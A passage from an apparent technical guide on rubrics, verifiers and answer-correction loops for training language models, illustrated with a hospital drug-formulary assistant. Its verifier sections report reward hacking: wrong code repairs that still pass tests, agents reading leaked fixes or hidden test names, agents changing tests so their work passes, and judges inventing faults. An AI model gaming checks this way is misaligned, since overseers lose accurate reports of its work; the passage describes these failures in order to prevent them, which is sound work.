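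*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also supports implicit aggregation, in which a single rating covers the whole checklist. This method scored 36.7 on the physicians' criteria, level with the grouped rubric. But a single rating can hide a violation as easily as an average can, and a loop that corrects failed answers still needs a verdict on each criterion.

### Combining judgement with code

A rubric can combine criteria that code checks with criteria that a language model judges. In RLR3, which Yu and colleagues built for questions about images, each criterion has a description, a type (essential or additional), a weight, a reference, and an optional tag that names a checking program. If a criterion has a tag, a language model extracts the relevant value from the answer, such as a time or a list, and the program compares it with the target. Otherwise, a language model scores the answer against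 the reference as 0, 0.5 or 1.

The extractor never sees the target, since it might copy the target instead of reporting what the answer contains. The hospital could likewise have a model list the recommended drugs without seeing the formulary, then have code look them up in it. Yu and colleagues also forbid a shortcut in which a model decides whether a complicated statement is true and code only confirms that the verdict was "true", so that the code adds nothing to the check.

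Scores from programs often bunch together. When a program measures how closely two texts match, an answer with one mistake and an answer with ten can both score above 0.9. RLR3 therefore stretches the differences within each group of answers before adding up the weights. It limits the stretching so that answers can't reach full credit when the whole group fails.

Across three training sets, RLR3 beat ordinary training with verifiable rewards by 0.8 to 1.7 points on the average of 15 benchmarks. Yu and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint using those same benchmarks, which inflates both methods' scores. They tested the code checks more directly by removing them. The verifier's accuracy on normal answers stayed at about 95%, but the rate at which it gave undeserved credit to answers that reasoned at length without reaching a conclusion rose from 11.5% to 15.1%.

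Criteria also determine what the verifier must be able to do. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) identified the capabilities needed for investment-banking tasks, in which AI agents produce spreadsheets and slides. They tagged each criterion with what a verifier must do to check it, merged the tags into nine capabilities, and labelled all 2,464 criteria with the capabilities they require. The most common was recomputing a figure from its inputs, the main need for 21.2% of criteria. Others included tracing a number from one file to another and applying accounting conventions that the criterion doesn't state. They concluded that a verifier should choose its own steps for each criterion, have read-only access to the agent's files in their original form, and receive the rules of the field separately from the criteria.

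Dücker and colleagues suggest that the medical counterpart of accounting conventions would be checking doses and contraindications against clinical guidelines. This needs thought early, because a judge cannot tell from the answer alone whether it meets the hospital's criterion "states the contraindication that applies to this patient". The judge also needs the patient's record and a drug reference. Without them, it might accept an answer that warns about pregnancy but overlooks the patient's ulcer.

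### One rubric for the requirement or one for each question

Gunjal and colleagues avoid this difficulty by writing the facts into the criteria, so that the judge needs nothing else. This requires a separate rubric for every question. Shan and Shao (2026) describe the trade-off in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. A fixed set of principles assumes the same standards suit every input, while rubrics for individual questions are only as reliable as whatever generates them.

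Gunjal and colleagues tried one fixed rubric for all questions, and it did worse than separate rubrics for each question. But its criteria were very general, such as whether the response is concise. A rubric for the hospital's clause would be much more specific, so their result doesn't count strongly against it. A shared rubric is also more practical, because a pharmacist can carefully review ten criteria but not ten thousand rubrics.

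*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) combines the two. A model selects the items in a general rubric that apply to a question, rewrites each one for that question, and records the original item. For example, "States the contraindication that applies to this patient" might become "explains that naproxen can make this patient's ulcer bleed". If a pharmacist finds a bad criterion, they can compare it with the original item to see whether that item needs rewording or the model adapted it badly. This seems best for the hospital, provided someone checks a sample of the rewritten criteria.

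### Experts and models as authors

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics by how accurately judges using them picked the better of two answers. Across 1,147 pairs, judges were 27 percentage points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones. The models restated explicit instructions well but often missed implied requirements, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary material, because the researchers selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted.

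This seems to conflict with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that model-written rubrics trained a model as well as physicians' rubrics did. Reference answers probably explain the difference. The models in *RubricBench* wrote rubrics from the instruction alone, and in the earlier study, model-written rubrics also fell behind when the models had no references.

The human procedure in *RubricBench* is easy to copy. Two annotators independently write between two and ten yes-or-no criteria, each covering a single constraint. They do this before seeing any answers, so they can't tailor the criteria to an answer they like. A senior reviewer then merges the two lists and keeps only what both support.

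Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of a rubric, though. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which generates financial rubrics with expert guidance, reproduced between 40.7% and 80.8% of the criteria in three expert-written sets. The lowest figure came from a set in which the experts had listed many facts the questions didn't ask for. Experts can also misjudge a criterion's importance. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared the weights in human-written rubrics with a five-member panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. In 10 of the 48 rubrics it could score, criteria with higher weights tended to get lower ratings from the panel.

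A cheaper way to use experts is to have them grade examples and explain their grades. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a model that rewrites questions so that a search system can find the answers. Experts graded about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2 and said why. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as keeping the meaning of the question, and described what earns 0, 1 or 2 on each. They then checked that a judge using the rubric ranked rewrites as the experts had, but the check is weaker because it used the same set of examples.

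For training, the researchers combined the rubric score with a program's measure of whether the search succeeded. Rewards differed within 44% of the groups of sampled rewrites, compared with 6.5% for a simple pass-or-fail reward, so GRPO had a training signal far more often. Search results improved by up to 6% on one measure and 6.7% on another. The researchers work in finance but ran the experiment on general-knowledge questions, so how well 100 graded examples capture specialist judgement remains open.

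### Calibrating the rubric

People need to test a rubric, whoever wrote it, before a judge applies it to thousands of answers. Several experts independently label the same sample, someone measures their agreement on each criterion, and the rubric's writers revise the criteria on which the experts disagree. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends doing this before automating anything, because a model that copies one expert may be learning that person's habits. It also recommends adding borderline examples to the rubric, especially those the experts initially disagreed on.

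People often disagree about a criterion because a few words are unclear or missing. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), one criterion required a blind person's guide cane to "have sections that are a white color". An annotator took this to mean at least two white sections, but the author would have accepted one. In *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (2026), five experts reviewed samples of one another's criteria and accepted 95.3%. The most common fault in the rest was a missing detail in an otherwise concrete criterion, such as which key should trigger an action. For the hospital, the criterion "states the contraindication" doesn't make clear whether "avoid in patients with ulcers" is enough or the answer must give the reason. The original requirement was to explain, so the criterion should require the reason.

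Ball suggests having experts label 500 to 1,000 examples and refining the rubric if kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.7 or lower. CAPE's own rubric for code correctness reached only 0.68. A fixed threshold can mislead, because kappa falls when nearly all the labels are the same. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators labelled 120 records of agents at work and agreed on 65.0% for one question. After one meeting to clarify the guideline, they labelled the same records again and agreed on 74.2%. Kappa was still only 0.31, partly because both answered "yes" at least 69% of the time. The hospital should therefore include plenty of faulty answers in its sample and report the percentage of agreement alongside kappa. It should also use new answers for the second round of labelling, since annotators may remember the ones they discussed.

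A disagreement between an expert and the judge can have several causes, and only some call for rewriting the criterion. *APTER* (2026) has experts review each case and decide whether the model's answer really failed, the judge made a mistake, the rubric for that question was faulty, or the general criteria behind the rubric were faulty. If the judge missed a warning that was plainly there, the judge needs correcting, and rewording a sound criterion could make matters worse.

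For the hospital, at least the final sample needs labels from pharmacists, preferably ones who didn't write the rubric. It would be cheaper to label the sample with several models and rewrite the criteria they disagree about. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this with five judges and three human-labelled datasets. On news summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria noticeably increased the judges' agreement with one another, but not with the human experts. On medical conversations and chat, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

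## Building and measuring the verifier

The hospital now has code for the formulary and a rubric for contraindications, and it needs a verifier to apply them to thousands of answers. A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of rule-breaking answers it passes, and its false rejection rate is the share of good answers it fails. The two kinds of error harm training differently, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a verifier.

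There are five main kinds:

| Verifier | How it reaches a verdict |
|---|---|
| Answer matcher | Extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference |
| Executed test | Runs the output, usually a program, and checks the results |
| Proof checker | Checks each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean |
| Prompted judge | A general language model reads the output with instructions or a rubric |
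| Trained judge | A language model that has learned to grade from labelled examples |

The formulary check works like the answer matcher, but with a list of permitted drugs instead of one right answer. Checking for contraindications requires a judge.

### Where errors enter

Gupta and Joshi trace verifier errors to four sources: the reference, the extraction of an answer from the output, the check itself, and access that lets the model alter the check.

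The references a verifier checks against are wrong more often than one might expect. In one study, researchers collected model answers that had been marked wrong, to use as bad labels, and 16.4% of them turned out to be right. Either the answer key was incomplete or the comparison had failed. The hospital's reference is its formulary file, and even correct code will return wrong verdicts if it reads last year's file.

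A judge model may have learned a reference that is now out of date. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight language models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and then retrained them with a different answer. The models gave the new answer when asked for the cure, but when asked whether a given answer was correct, they could accept both the old one and the new one. A judge that once learned the hospital's list may likewise go on approving a drug that the hospital has dropped. The judge's instructions should therefore include the current list, or better still, code should do the lookup.

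Extraction causes many errors unrelated to the difficulty of the subject. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four configurations of common mathematics checkers on rewrites of the reference answer that kept its meaning, so every rejection was a mistake. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of them. Under the library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, and even a full stop after the answer could cause a rejection. Real outputs don't contain these variations in the same proportions, so the figures aren't error rates in use, but they show how much the checkers' results depend on settings that few papers report.

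A checker can also crash or stop without returning a verdict. One of the four returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites and was right about all the others. If the program records a crash as a rejection, this checker will look too strict on good answers, and its crashes on bad answers will look like correct rejections. It is safer to count missing verdicts separately.

For the formulary, the language model that parses each answer does the extraction. Ball reports that stronger models reduced the parsing error rate from 11.4% to 3.2%, and that having several models parse each output together reduced it to 1.4%. Repeated runs of one parser agreed 99.6% of the time, so running it again would rarely reveal its mistakes. The worst mistake is to overlook an off-list drug, because the answer then passes verification.

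Ball found that models trained with better parsing broke the rules less often, with a correlation of 0.94, and estimates that each percentage point of parsing error adds about 0.8 points to the final violation rate. The size of that effect is doubtful. Ball's two versions of the loop ended with average violation rates of 5.6% and 2.5%, so if their parsing errors were 11.4% and 3.2%, each point of error added closer to 0.4 points. It is still plausible that better parsing reduces violations. In the worst case, the parser leaves out a drug, but the hospital can easily guard against this by searching each answer for every name in a drug dictionary and flagging any that the parser missed. It should also measure the trained model with a different parser, because one that misses a drug during training will probably miss it in the test.

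Even with a sound reference and clean extraction, a verifier may test too little. Tests of programs are the clearest case. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests, models' pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) used an automated attacker to search for wrong repairs to real software that would still pass the tests. The attacker found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, and for 18.4% it needed only one attempt. These percentages don't measure how often an ordinary wrong repair would pass, but they matter because training pushes a model toward any repair that passes, including a wrong one.

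Access is mainly a problem for agents that work in a file system. During the training run in *Avalon-M1* (2026), the developers made 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training environments. One public environment had left the correct repair in the project's version history, where the agent could read it, and another returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback. Letting an agent edit the tests is worse, because it may learn to change them so that its work passes. Dücker and colleagues prevent this by starting their judge only after the agent has finished. The judge works on a temporary copy of the files under a separate user account, so neither can change the other's work.

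### Which way a verifier errs

One study compared a rule-based checker with a language model judge on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones. The judge rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi think the direction of a verifier's error depends on what it checks and who built it. They found too many exceptions to conclude that code is strict and models are lenient.

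Verifiers differ in how they treat answers their authors didn't foresee. An answer matcher passes only what it recognises, so it fails a right answer written in an unexpected form. Rule checkers reject 7% to 14% of right answers in mathematics, but 42% to 65% in general science, where there are more ways to write an answer. A set of tests, by contrast, passes a program unless a test catches a fault. The formulary check is a simple lookup, but like the tests, it passes an answer unless it finds a fault, in this case an off-list drug. The zero false acceptances on MATH-500 therefore don't show how well the formulary check will do.

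A proof checker such as Lean reliably checks whether a proof is valid, but the formal statement being proved may not match what people meant. An audit of five collections of Lean problems produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true, so that a worthless proof would pass, and others that were impossible to prove, so that every attempt would fail.

When a language model wrote extra tests to catch incorrect software repairs, 61.9% of its tests were defective and rejected the correct repair. Judges also differ in how often they accept wrong answers and reject right ones. One trained reward model for mathematics accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Instructions can shift this balance. When Dücker and colleagues gave their judge written guidance on investment banking conventions, it marked criteria as unmet 2.2 percentage points more often.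 It caught more real failures but also raised more false alarms, with no clear gain overall.

A checker's average error rate can hide an error that it always makes under some condition. One of Xin's checkers allowed numerical answers to differ from the reference by one part in ten thousand. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the reference was above that. The overall false acceptance rate of 16.0% doesn't show this pattern. The formulary check could develop a similar fault if a programmer made it tolerate spelling mistakes. It might then match hydroxyzine, which treats itching, with hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure.

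The closest figures for the contraindications come from a study of medical rubrics, in which a weak judge accepted 10.3% of unmet criteria and rejected 6.8% of met ones. A panel of stronger models decided which criteria were met, so either rate might have been higher or lower if doctors had decided instead.

### How much of the accepted set is right

The model learns from the accepted set, so what matters for training is the share of accepted answers that are right, which we can call the purity of the set. It depends on both error rates and on how often the model was right to begin with. By Bayes' rule,

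purity = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a]

where p is the share of all answers that are right, r is the false rejection rate and a is the false acceptance rate. The top of the fraction is the right answers that pass, and the bottom is everything that passes.

Take the judge from MATH-500 and suppose it grades 1,000 answers, of which 500 are right. It passes 419 of the right answers and 168 of the wrong ones, so 71% of the accepted set is right. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers are right, it passes 84 right answers and 302 wrong ones, and the purity is 22%. The last column shows how low the judge's false acceptance rate would have to be for 99% purity, if it went on rejecting 16.2% of right answers:

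| Answers that are right | Purity with this judge | False acceptance rate needed for 99% purity |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 71% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 22% | 0.09% |

Passing this judge multiplies the odds that an answer is right by (1 − r)/a, or about 2.5, whatever the starting odds. That is a useful improvement when the model already meets the requirement nine times out of ten. When it succeeds only one time in ten, most of the answers it learns from will still be wrong, and later rounds will build on those mistakes. The judge is therefore least useful for the hard requirements, where the hospital most needs training.

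Lowering the false acceptance rate raises purity far more than lowering the false rejection rate. When half of the answers are right, halving the judge's false rejections raises purity from 71% to 73%, while halving its false acceptances raises it to 83%. For a hard requirement, a verifier that rejects many good answers is therefore acceptable if it hardly ever passes a bad one. The hospital could move part of the criterion into code or ask the judge narrower questions. It could also use a corrector to improve the answers before they reach the judge, which raises p if the corrector usually succeeds.

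Purity can also vary a great deal between questions. Suppose nine tenths of the doctors' questions are routine, and the assistant gets 90% of them right, while the other tenth concern rare drug interactions, and it gets 10% of those right. The accepted set will be 92% pure overall but only 22% pure for the questions about rare interactions, which will supply half of the set's bad answers.

False rejections can also leave the accepted set short of hard examples. In one test, a verifier that worked without reference answers wrongly rejected 49.0% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Having a judge recheck whatever the rule checker rejects can recover right answers, but it also lets in wrong ones, because most of the rejected answers are wrong. If half of all answers were right and the judge makes errors on the rejected ones at its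 usual rates, the recheck recovers most of the lost answers but lowers the share of accepted answers that are right from 100% to 75%. A study that used a small trained model in this way still improved mathematics scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points, so rechecking can work with a good enough judge. The study didn't report that model's false acceptance rate, so we can't tell from it how accurate the judge needs to be.

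### Training a judge to find real faults

A model that gets better at a task through the loop does not necessarily become a better judge of it. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen models to solve mathematics problems, then had them judge another model's solutions. The smallest model's accuracy as a judge barely changed, from 45.6% to 46.0%, while the middle one's fell from 59.8% to 55.2% and the largest one's rose from 64.5% to 68.8%. When the researchers instead trained the models only to judge their own answers, all three became better judges, reaching 62.3%, 65.7% and 69.5%, and they solved about as many problems as the models trained to solve them. Judging therefore seems to need its own training, and it isn't safe to assume that the model from the latest round can grade the next one.

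The most detailed account of such training is DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted a model that could write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Comparing final answers can't verify a proof, and proof checkers can't read ordinary language, so they trained a verifier. It reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, and lists any faults before giving a score. A complete proof earns 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps earns 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error earns 0.

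DeepSeekMath-V2 collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. It then trained the verifier with reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between the verifier's score and the mathematician's, as long as the verifier's output followed the required format.

Because this reward depends only on the score, the verifier can earn full reward on a proof that deserves 0 by giving it 0 and inventing the reason. The hospital would have the same problem with a judge that correctly fails an answer but complains that it "does not mention the patient's ulcer", when the answer mentions the ulcer and gets the dose wrong. A corrector that follows this complaint will repair the wrong thing.

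Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with meta-verification, a second check on the verifier's own findings. Mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's analyses, asking whether the reported faults existed and whether they justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these grades. The researchers then trained the verifier again with a new reward:

reward = format × score accuracy × meta-verifier's grade

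Because the reward terms are multiplied, the verifier can receive zero reward for a correct score if it justifies that score with an invented fault. On proofs held back from training, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied both the reward and these grades, so part of the rise may come from writing analyses that this particular model grades highly.

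Ball used the same reward formula in CAPE and reports that verifiers invented faults 19% of the time without meta-verification and 4% with it. The meta-verifier scores each reported fault separately and keeps only those above a threshold. Ball also removes training examples in which the verifier invented a fault, or gives them less weight. DeepSeek's 0.96 is an average grade, not a count of faults, so it isn't directly comparable with the drop to 4%, but both results suggest that a second model can catch many invented faults. Checking whether an answer mentions an ulcer is easier than reading it for anything that might be wrong.

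However, meta-verification can only check faults that the verifier has reported. It can keep a good answer from being rejected for a fault it doesn't have, but it can't find faults that the verifier missed, so it doesn't reduce false acceptances. It may even add some by dismissing real faults, so anyone who uses it should also count the real faults it dismisses. Ball's best trained verifiers reached a correlation of 0.87 with expert judgment, and Ball recommends adding human review where the stakes are high.

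Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on the same proof to find missed faults. If one reading finds a fault 60% of the time, eight independent readings will all miss it less than 0.1% of the time. However, readings by similar models are far from independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. At the same 60% rate, two independent readings would both miss the fault 16% of the time.

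### How the proof writer and the verifier improved each other

Shao and colleagues then trained a model to write proofs, with the verifier's score as the main part of its reward. At first, the model tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore had it follow each proof with an assessment of that proof, and based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the assessment. The reward for the assessment depended on how well it predicted the verifier's score and whether it identified real faults.

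A writer that produces a proof with a fatal error earns 0.24 if it accurately admits the error and nothing if it claims a perfect score. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the writer gains most by finding and fixing its own mistakes before it answers.

As the proofs improved, their remaining errors became harder to see, and the verifier often missed them in a single reading. Such proofs are good training material for the verifier, provided someone can label them. In the early rounds mathematicians did this with the help of the verifier's analyses. Later the researchers automated it:

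1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier gives several opinions, and a majority must confirm the fault.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score given, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets a 1.
5. Any other proof goes to a human expert or is left out.

Shao and colleagues used the new labels to train a better verifier, then used that verifier to train a better writer. In the last two rounds, the automatic procedure replaced human labelling entirely. They write that its labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they don't report the rate of agreement. The rate matters because a flawed proof enters the training data labelled as perfect if every reading misses the flaw.

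The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition whose best human score that year was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores don't rely on the verifier's own grading. The model used a great deal of computation to get these results. For each problem, it wrote 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and refined the best of them for up to 16 rounds. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually identified real faults in its own work. This is good evidence that a trained verifier can guide both training and the choice of a final answer, at least in a subject with clear standards of proof. However, these results don't show how often the verifier accepts a bad proof in one reading, which is the rate used in the purity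 formula.

### Auditing the verifier

The hospital can't get that figure from its training logs. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for a verifier that passes every correct answer and some incorrect ones. The logs contain the questions, the answers, the verdicts and everything that follows from them, such as changes to the model's weights. None of this depends on whether an accepted answer is right. A run that accepted no wrong answers and a run that accepted many can therefore leave identical logs, and no program that reads only the logs can tell them apart. A pharmacist who reads the logs may well spot a bad answer, but only by using knowledge that the logs don't contain.

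Someone therefore has to label a sample by hand. The sample should come from the hospital's own model and questions, because published error rates don't transfer well. When Dücker and colleagues moved one verifier from investment banking to personal tasks such as scheduling, its error rate rose from 10.3% to 21.8%, while their own verifier's fell from 9.2% to 5.3%.

Their labelling method is worth copying. Two practising bankers independently judged 2,464 criteria and agreed on 92.1% of them (kappa 0.82), and a senior reviewer settled the differences. Of the criteria, 66.3% were met, so a verifier that always answered "met" would have been 66.3% accurate while missing every failure. An audit should therefore report both error rates. It should also report them separately for each kind of criterion, because accuracy can vary widely between kinds. Their verifier was wrong on 4.8% of the criteria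 that asked whether a figure matched its source and on 16.1% of those about visual presentation.

For the hospital, the audit could go like this:

1. Draw a random sample of the current model's answers from those the verifier passed, and another from those it failed.
2. Have two pharmacists label each answer against the original requirement, without seeing the verdict, and a third settle any disagreements.
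3. Scale the results up to the full set of answers, then calculate both error rates with intervals.
4. Record the verifier's version and settings, and how often it returned no verdict.

The scaling in step 3 is easy to forget. Suppose the verifier passes 8,000 of 10,000 answers and fails 2,000, and the pharmacists label 200 from each group. They find that 10 of the passed answers and 160 of the failed ones break the rule. Scaling these counts to the full groups gives 400 violations among the passed answers and 1,600 among the failed ones, so the false acceptance rate is 400/2,000, or 20%. Pooling the 400 labelled answers without scaling would give 10/170, or 6%, and would turn a false rejection rate of 5% into 17%.

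The interval matters just as much, because the estimate rests on only ten violations. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions that also works for very small counts, runs from 2.7% to 9.0% for 10 out of 200. Between about 220 and 720 of the passed answers therefore break the rule, and the false acceptance rate could be from 12% to 31%, before allowing for uncertainty about the failed answers. If the pharmacists had found no violations, the interval would still have reached 1.9%. A hospital that wants to show that fewer than one in a hundred accepted answers breaks the rule needs about 400 labelled accepted answers with no violations.

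Xin's method can supplement the labels with almost no extra work. A programmer takes answers that a pharmacist has approved and changes only their form, for example by adding a full stop or replacing a generic name with a brand name. The verifier should still pass them. The programmer then replaces a permitted drug with one that isn't on the list, and the verifier should fail every such answer. These tests show which mistakes the verifier can make, but estimating how often it makes them requires the random sample.

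The hospital should draw a fresh sample in every round and recalculate the purity before it trains on the accepted set, because the verifier's errors change with the answers it grades. According to Gupta and Joshi, one verifier that worked without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. That comparison didn't involve training, and direct evidence from training runs is still scarce. In one training run with a weak medical judge, though, the share of newly credited criteria that the model hadn't met grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

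## Generating candidates and correcting the failures

Once the hospital knows how far it can trust its verifier, it can have the assistant answer questions and use the verifier to check the answers. It first has to choose the questions, and the choice matters because training can only use the answers they produce. It can start with questions doctors have actually asked, leaving in their abbreviations and typing errors. Dangerous cases are rare among these, so the hospital should add some on purpose, such as patients with kidney failure or unusual combinations of drugs.

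The set also needs questions where the rule conflicts with being helpful. A doctor may ask for an off-list drug by name, or nothing on the list may be safe for the patient. In the second case, the assistant should say so and refer the doctor to a pharmacist. Without such questions in training, it may learn to always name a listed drug. The hospital should also include questions that only mention an off-list drug, such as one about its side effects, so that the assistant learns to answer them normally.

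Ball did something similar for a rule against unsafe code. Standard programming exercises are unlikely to lead a model to write unsafe code, so Ball added synthetic examples with unsafe patterns, such as database queries open to attack. The base model broke the rule in 38.2% of its answers on this mixture. That figure depends on the mixture, so it doesn't measure how often the model would write unsafe code in ordinary use.

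Variety probably matters more than the number of questions. When Ball trained on a random quarter of the examples, the final violation rate rose only from 2.5% to 3.5%. But a random quarter keeps roughly the same mix of cases, so this result doesn't show that any kind of case can be left out.

### How many answers to sample

Sampling several answers to each question makes it more likely that at least one will pass. If each answer passes with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes is

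1 − (1 − p)^k

A 95% chance of at least one pass takes five attempts when p is 50%, 29 when p is 10% and 299 when p is 1%.

The formula needs p for one question, but people usually know only the average over all questions. Using the average can give an estimate that is far too optimistic. Ball's base model broke the rules in about 35% of its answers, averaged over three kinds of task. If every attempt at every question had a 35% chance of failing, all eight attempts would fail about 0.02% of the time. Taking the first of eight answers that passed every rule actually left a violation rate of 4.5%, about 200 times as high.

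One explanation is that failures cluster on the same questions. Suppose the model always fails on 4.5% of the questions and fails 32% of the time on the rest. Its average failure rate is then 35%, and after eight attempts 4.5% of the questions still have no good answer. Both numbers match Ball's figures.

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) gives direct evidence of such clustering in mathematics. Models of three sizes each answered 2,242 hard questions 12 times. Depending on the model, 1.6% to 5.0% of the questions never got a right answer. When the researchers sampled four new answers to each of those questions, at most 2.9% of the new answers were right, and the largest model got none right.

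The other explanation is that the verifier accepts some bad answers. If the assistant never answers a certain question well, and the verifier accepts 5% of bad answers, the chance that at least one of eight passes is 34%, provided the verifier's errors are independent. Sampling more answers raises that chance. Counting the questions on which the verifier rejected all eight answers would show how much each explanation contributes.

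It makes sense for the hospital to start with about four answers per question and sample more only where none of them pass. After 16 or 32 failures, more sampling is unlikely to help, so the question should go to a corrector. If an answer passes only after a long run of failures, a pharmacist should read it, because there is a good chance the verifier is wrong.

### What happens if failures are only discarded

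In the earlier example, the assistant got 90% of routine questions right but only 10% of questions about rare drug interactions, which made up a tenth of the total. With 10,000 such questions and one attempt at each, even a perfect verifier would accept 8,100 routine answers and 100 about rare interactions. Answers about rare interactions would then make up only 1.2% of the training data.

Sampling eight answers per question doesn't change this share if the hospital keeps every answer that passes, because the routine questions also yield eight times as many. Keeping only one answer per question raises the share to about 6%, or less if the failures cluster on particular questions. Questions with no passing answer drop out altogether, and these are where the assistant most needs to improve. STaR stopped improving for this reason until its developers added hints.

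### Three kinds of correction

Correction keeps those questions in the training data. Ball distinguishes three kinds and gives a success rate for each:

| Correction | When to use it | Hospital example | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a value | The verdict contains the right value | Wrong extension for the on-call pharmacist | 99.7% |
| Insert a template | A standard element is missing | No line on how to report side effects | 97.3% |
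| Rewrite | The meaning has to change | No explanation of a contraindication | 94.6% |

A program can make the first two kinds of change. For the third, a language model rewrites the answer, with instructions to change as little as possible. Even if every failure needed a rewrite, a base model that passes 65% of the time would have an acceptable answer to about 98% of its questions. The remaining 2% are probably the hardest, so the hospital should list them for a pharmacist to answer.

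Success here presumably means that the corrected answer passed CAPE's second check, so the rates would count any bad corrections the check missed as successes. Replacing a value is more likely to produce a bad correction than its 99.7% success rate suggests. Suppose the assistant recommends 80 mg of atorvastatin, and a program changes the name to simvastatin because this hospital stocks simvastatin but not atorvastatin. The answer now passes the formulary check. But 80 mg is an ordinary high dose of atorvastatin, while regulators warn against starting patients on that much simvastatin because it can damage muscle. To catch this, the second check has to cover the dose as well as the name, so the specification has to mention doses.

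### Telling a model exactly what failed

Models differ widely in how well they rewrite an answer to fix a known fault. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program could check, such as an exact word count or a list of forbidden words. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions to remove them all. Average success rates ranged from 17.4% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

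A larger model isn't always a better corrector. When the task was to hit an exact word count, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 79.4% of the time, while Qwen3 32B, a model four times its size, succeeded 30.0% of the time. The quality of the first drafts doesn't explain such gaps. When Llama and Qwen3 14B corrected the same drafts, all written by Qwen3 14B, Llama succeeded 84.6% of the time and Qwen3 14B 15.8%. Counting words is unusually hard for language models, and most of them did much better on rules that combined a set number of sentences with sentence lengths or forbidden words. Still, Ball's 94.6% applies to one corrector and one set of rules, so the hospital should measure the success rate of its own corrector on its own rules.

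Between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the kind of rule, contained a draft identical to an earlier one. On exact word counts, runs that had repeated a draft by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed afterwards. When two of the models got stuck, Jiang and colleagues tried deleting the earlier drafts and feedback from the conversation. The next draft was then new 42 and 49 percentage points more often, but final success rose by only 11 and 5 points. If a corrector returns the same text twice, passing that text to a different model is probably better than asking again.

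### Can the model correct itself?

Correction would take fewer resources if the assistant could find and fix its own mistakes without an outside check. In Self-Refine, published in 2023, a single model wrote an answer, criticised it and rewrote it, with no extra training. Later that year, Huang and colleagues reported that models often failed to improve their reasoning this way when they weren't told whether the first answer was wrong. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) summarise the debate and note that some of the gains in earlier work had depended on access to the right answers. The main difficulty seems to be finding the mistake, according to the research reviewed in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026).

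*Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) summarises two problems that Kumar and colleagues found with fine-tuning models on examples of corrections. Some models learned to fix the original model's mistakes but not the ones they made after training. Others learned to write a good first answer and then hardly revised it. Kumar and colleagues responded in 2024 with SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to revise its answers. But the 2026 paper found that reinforcement learning didn't produce self-correction in Korean when the models couldn't reason well in Korean.

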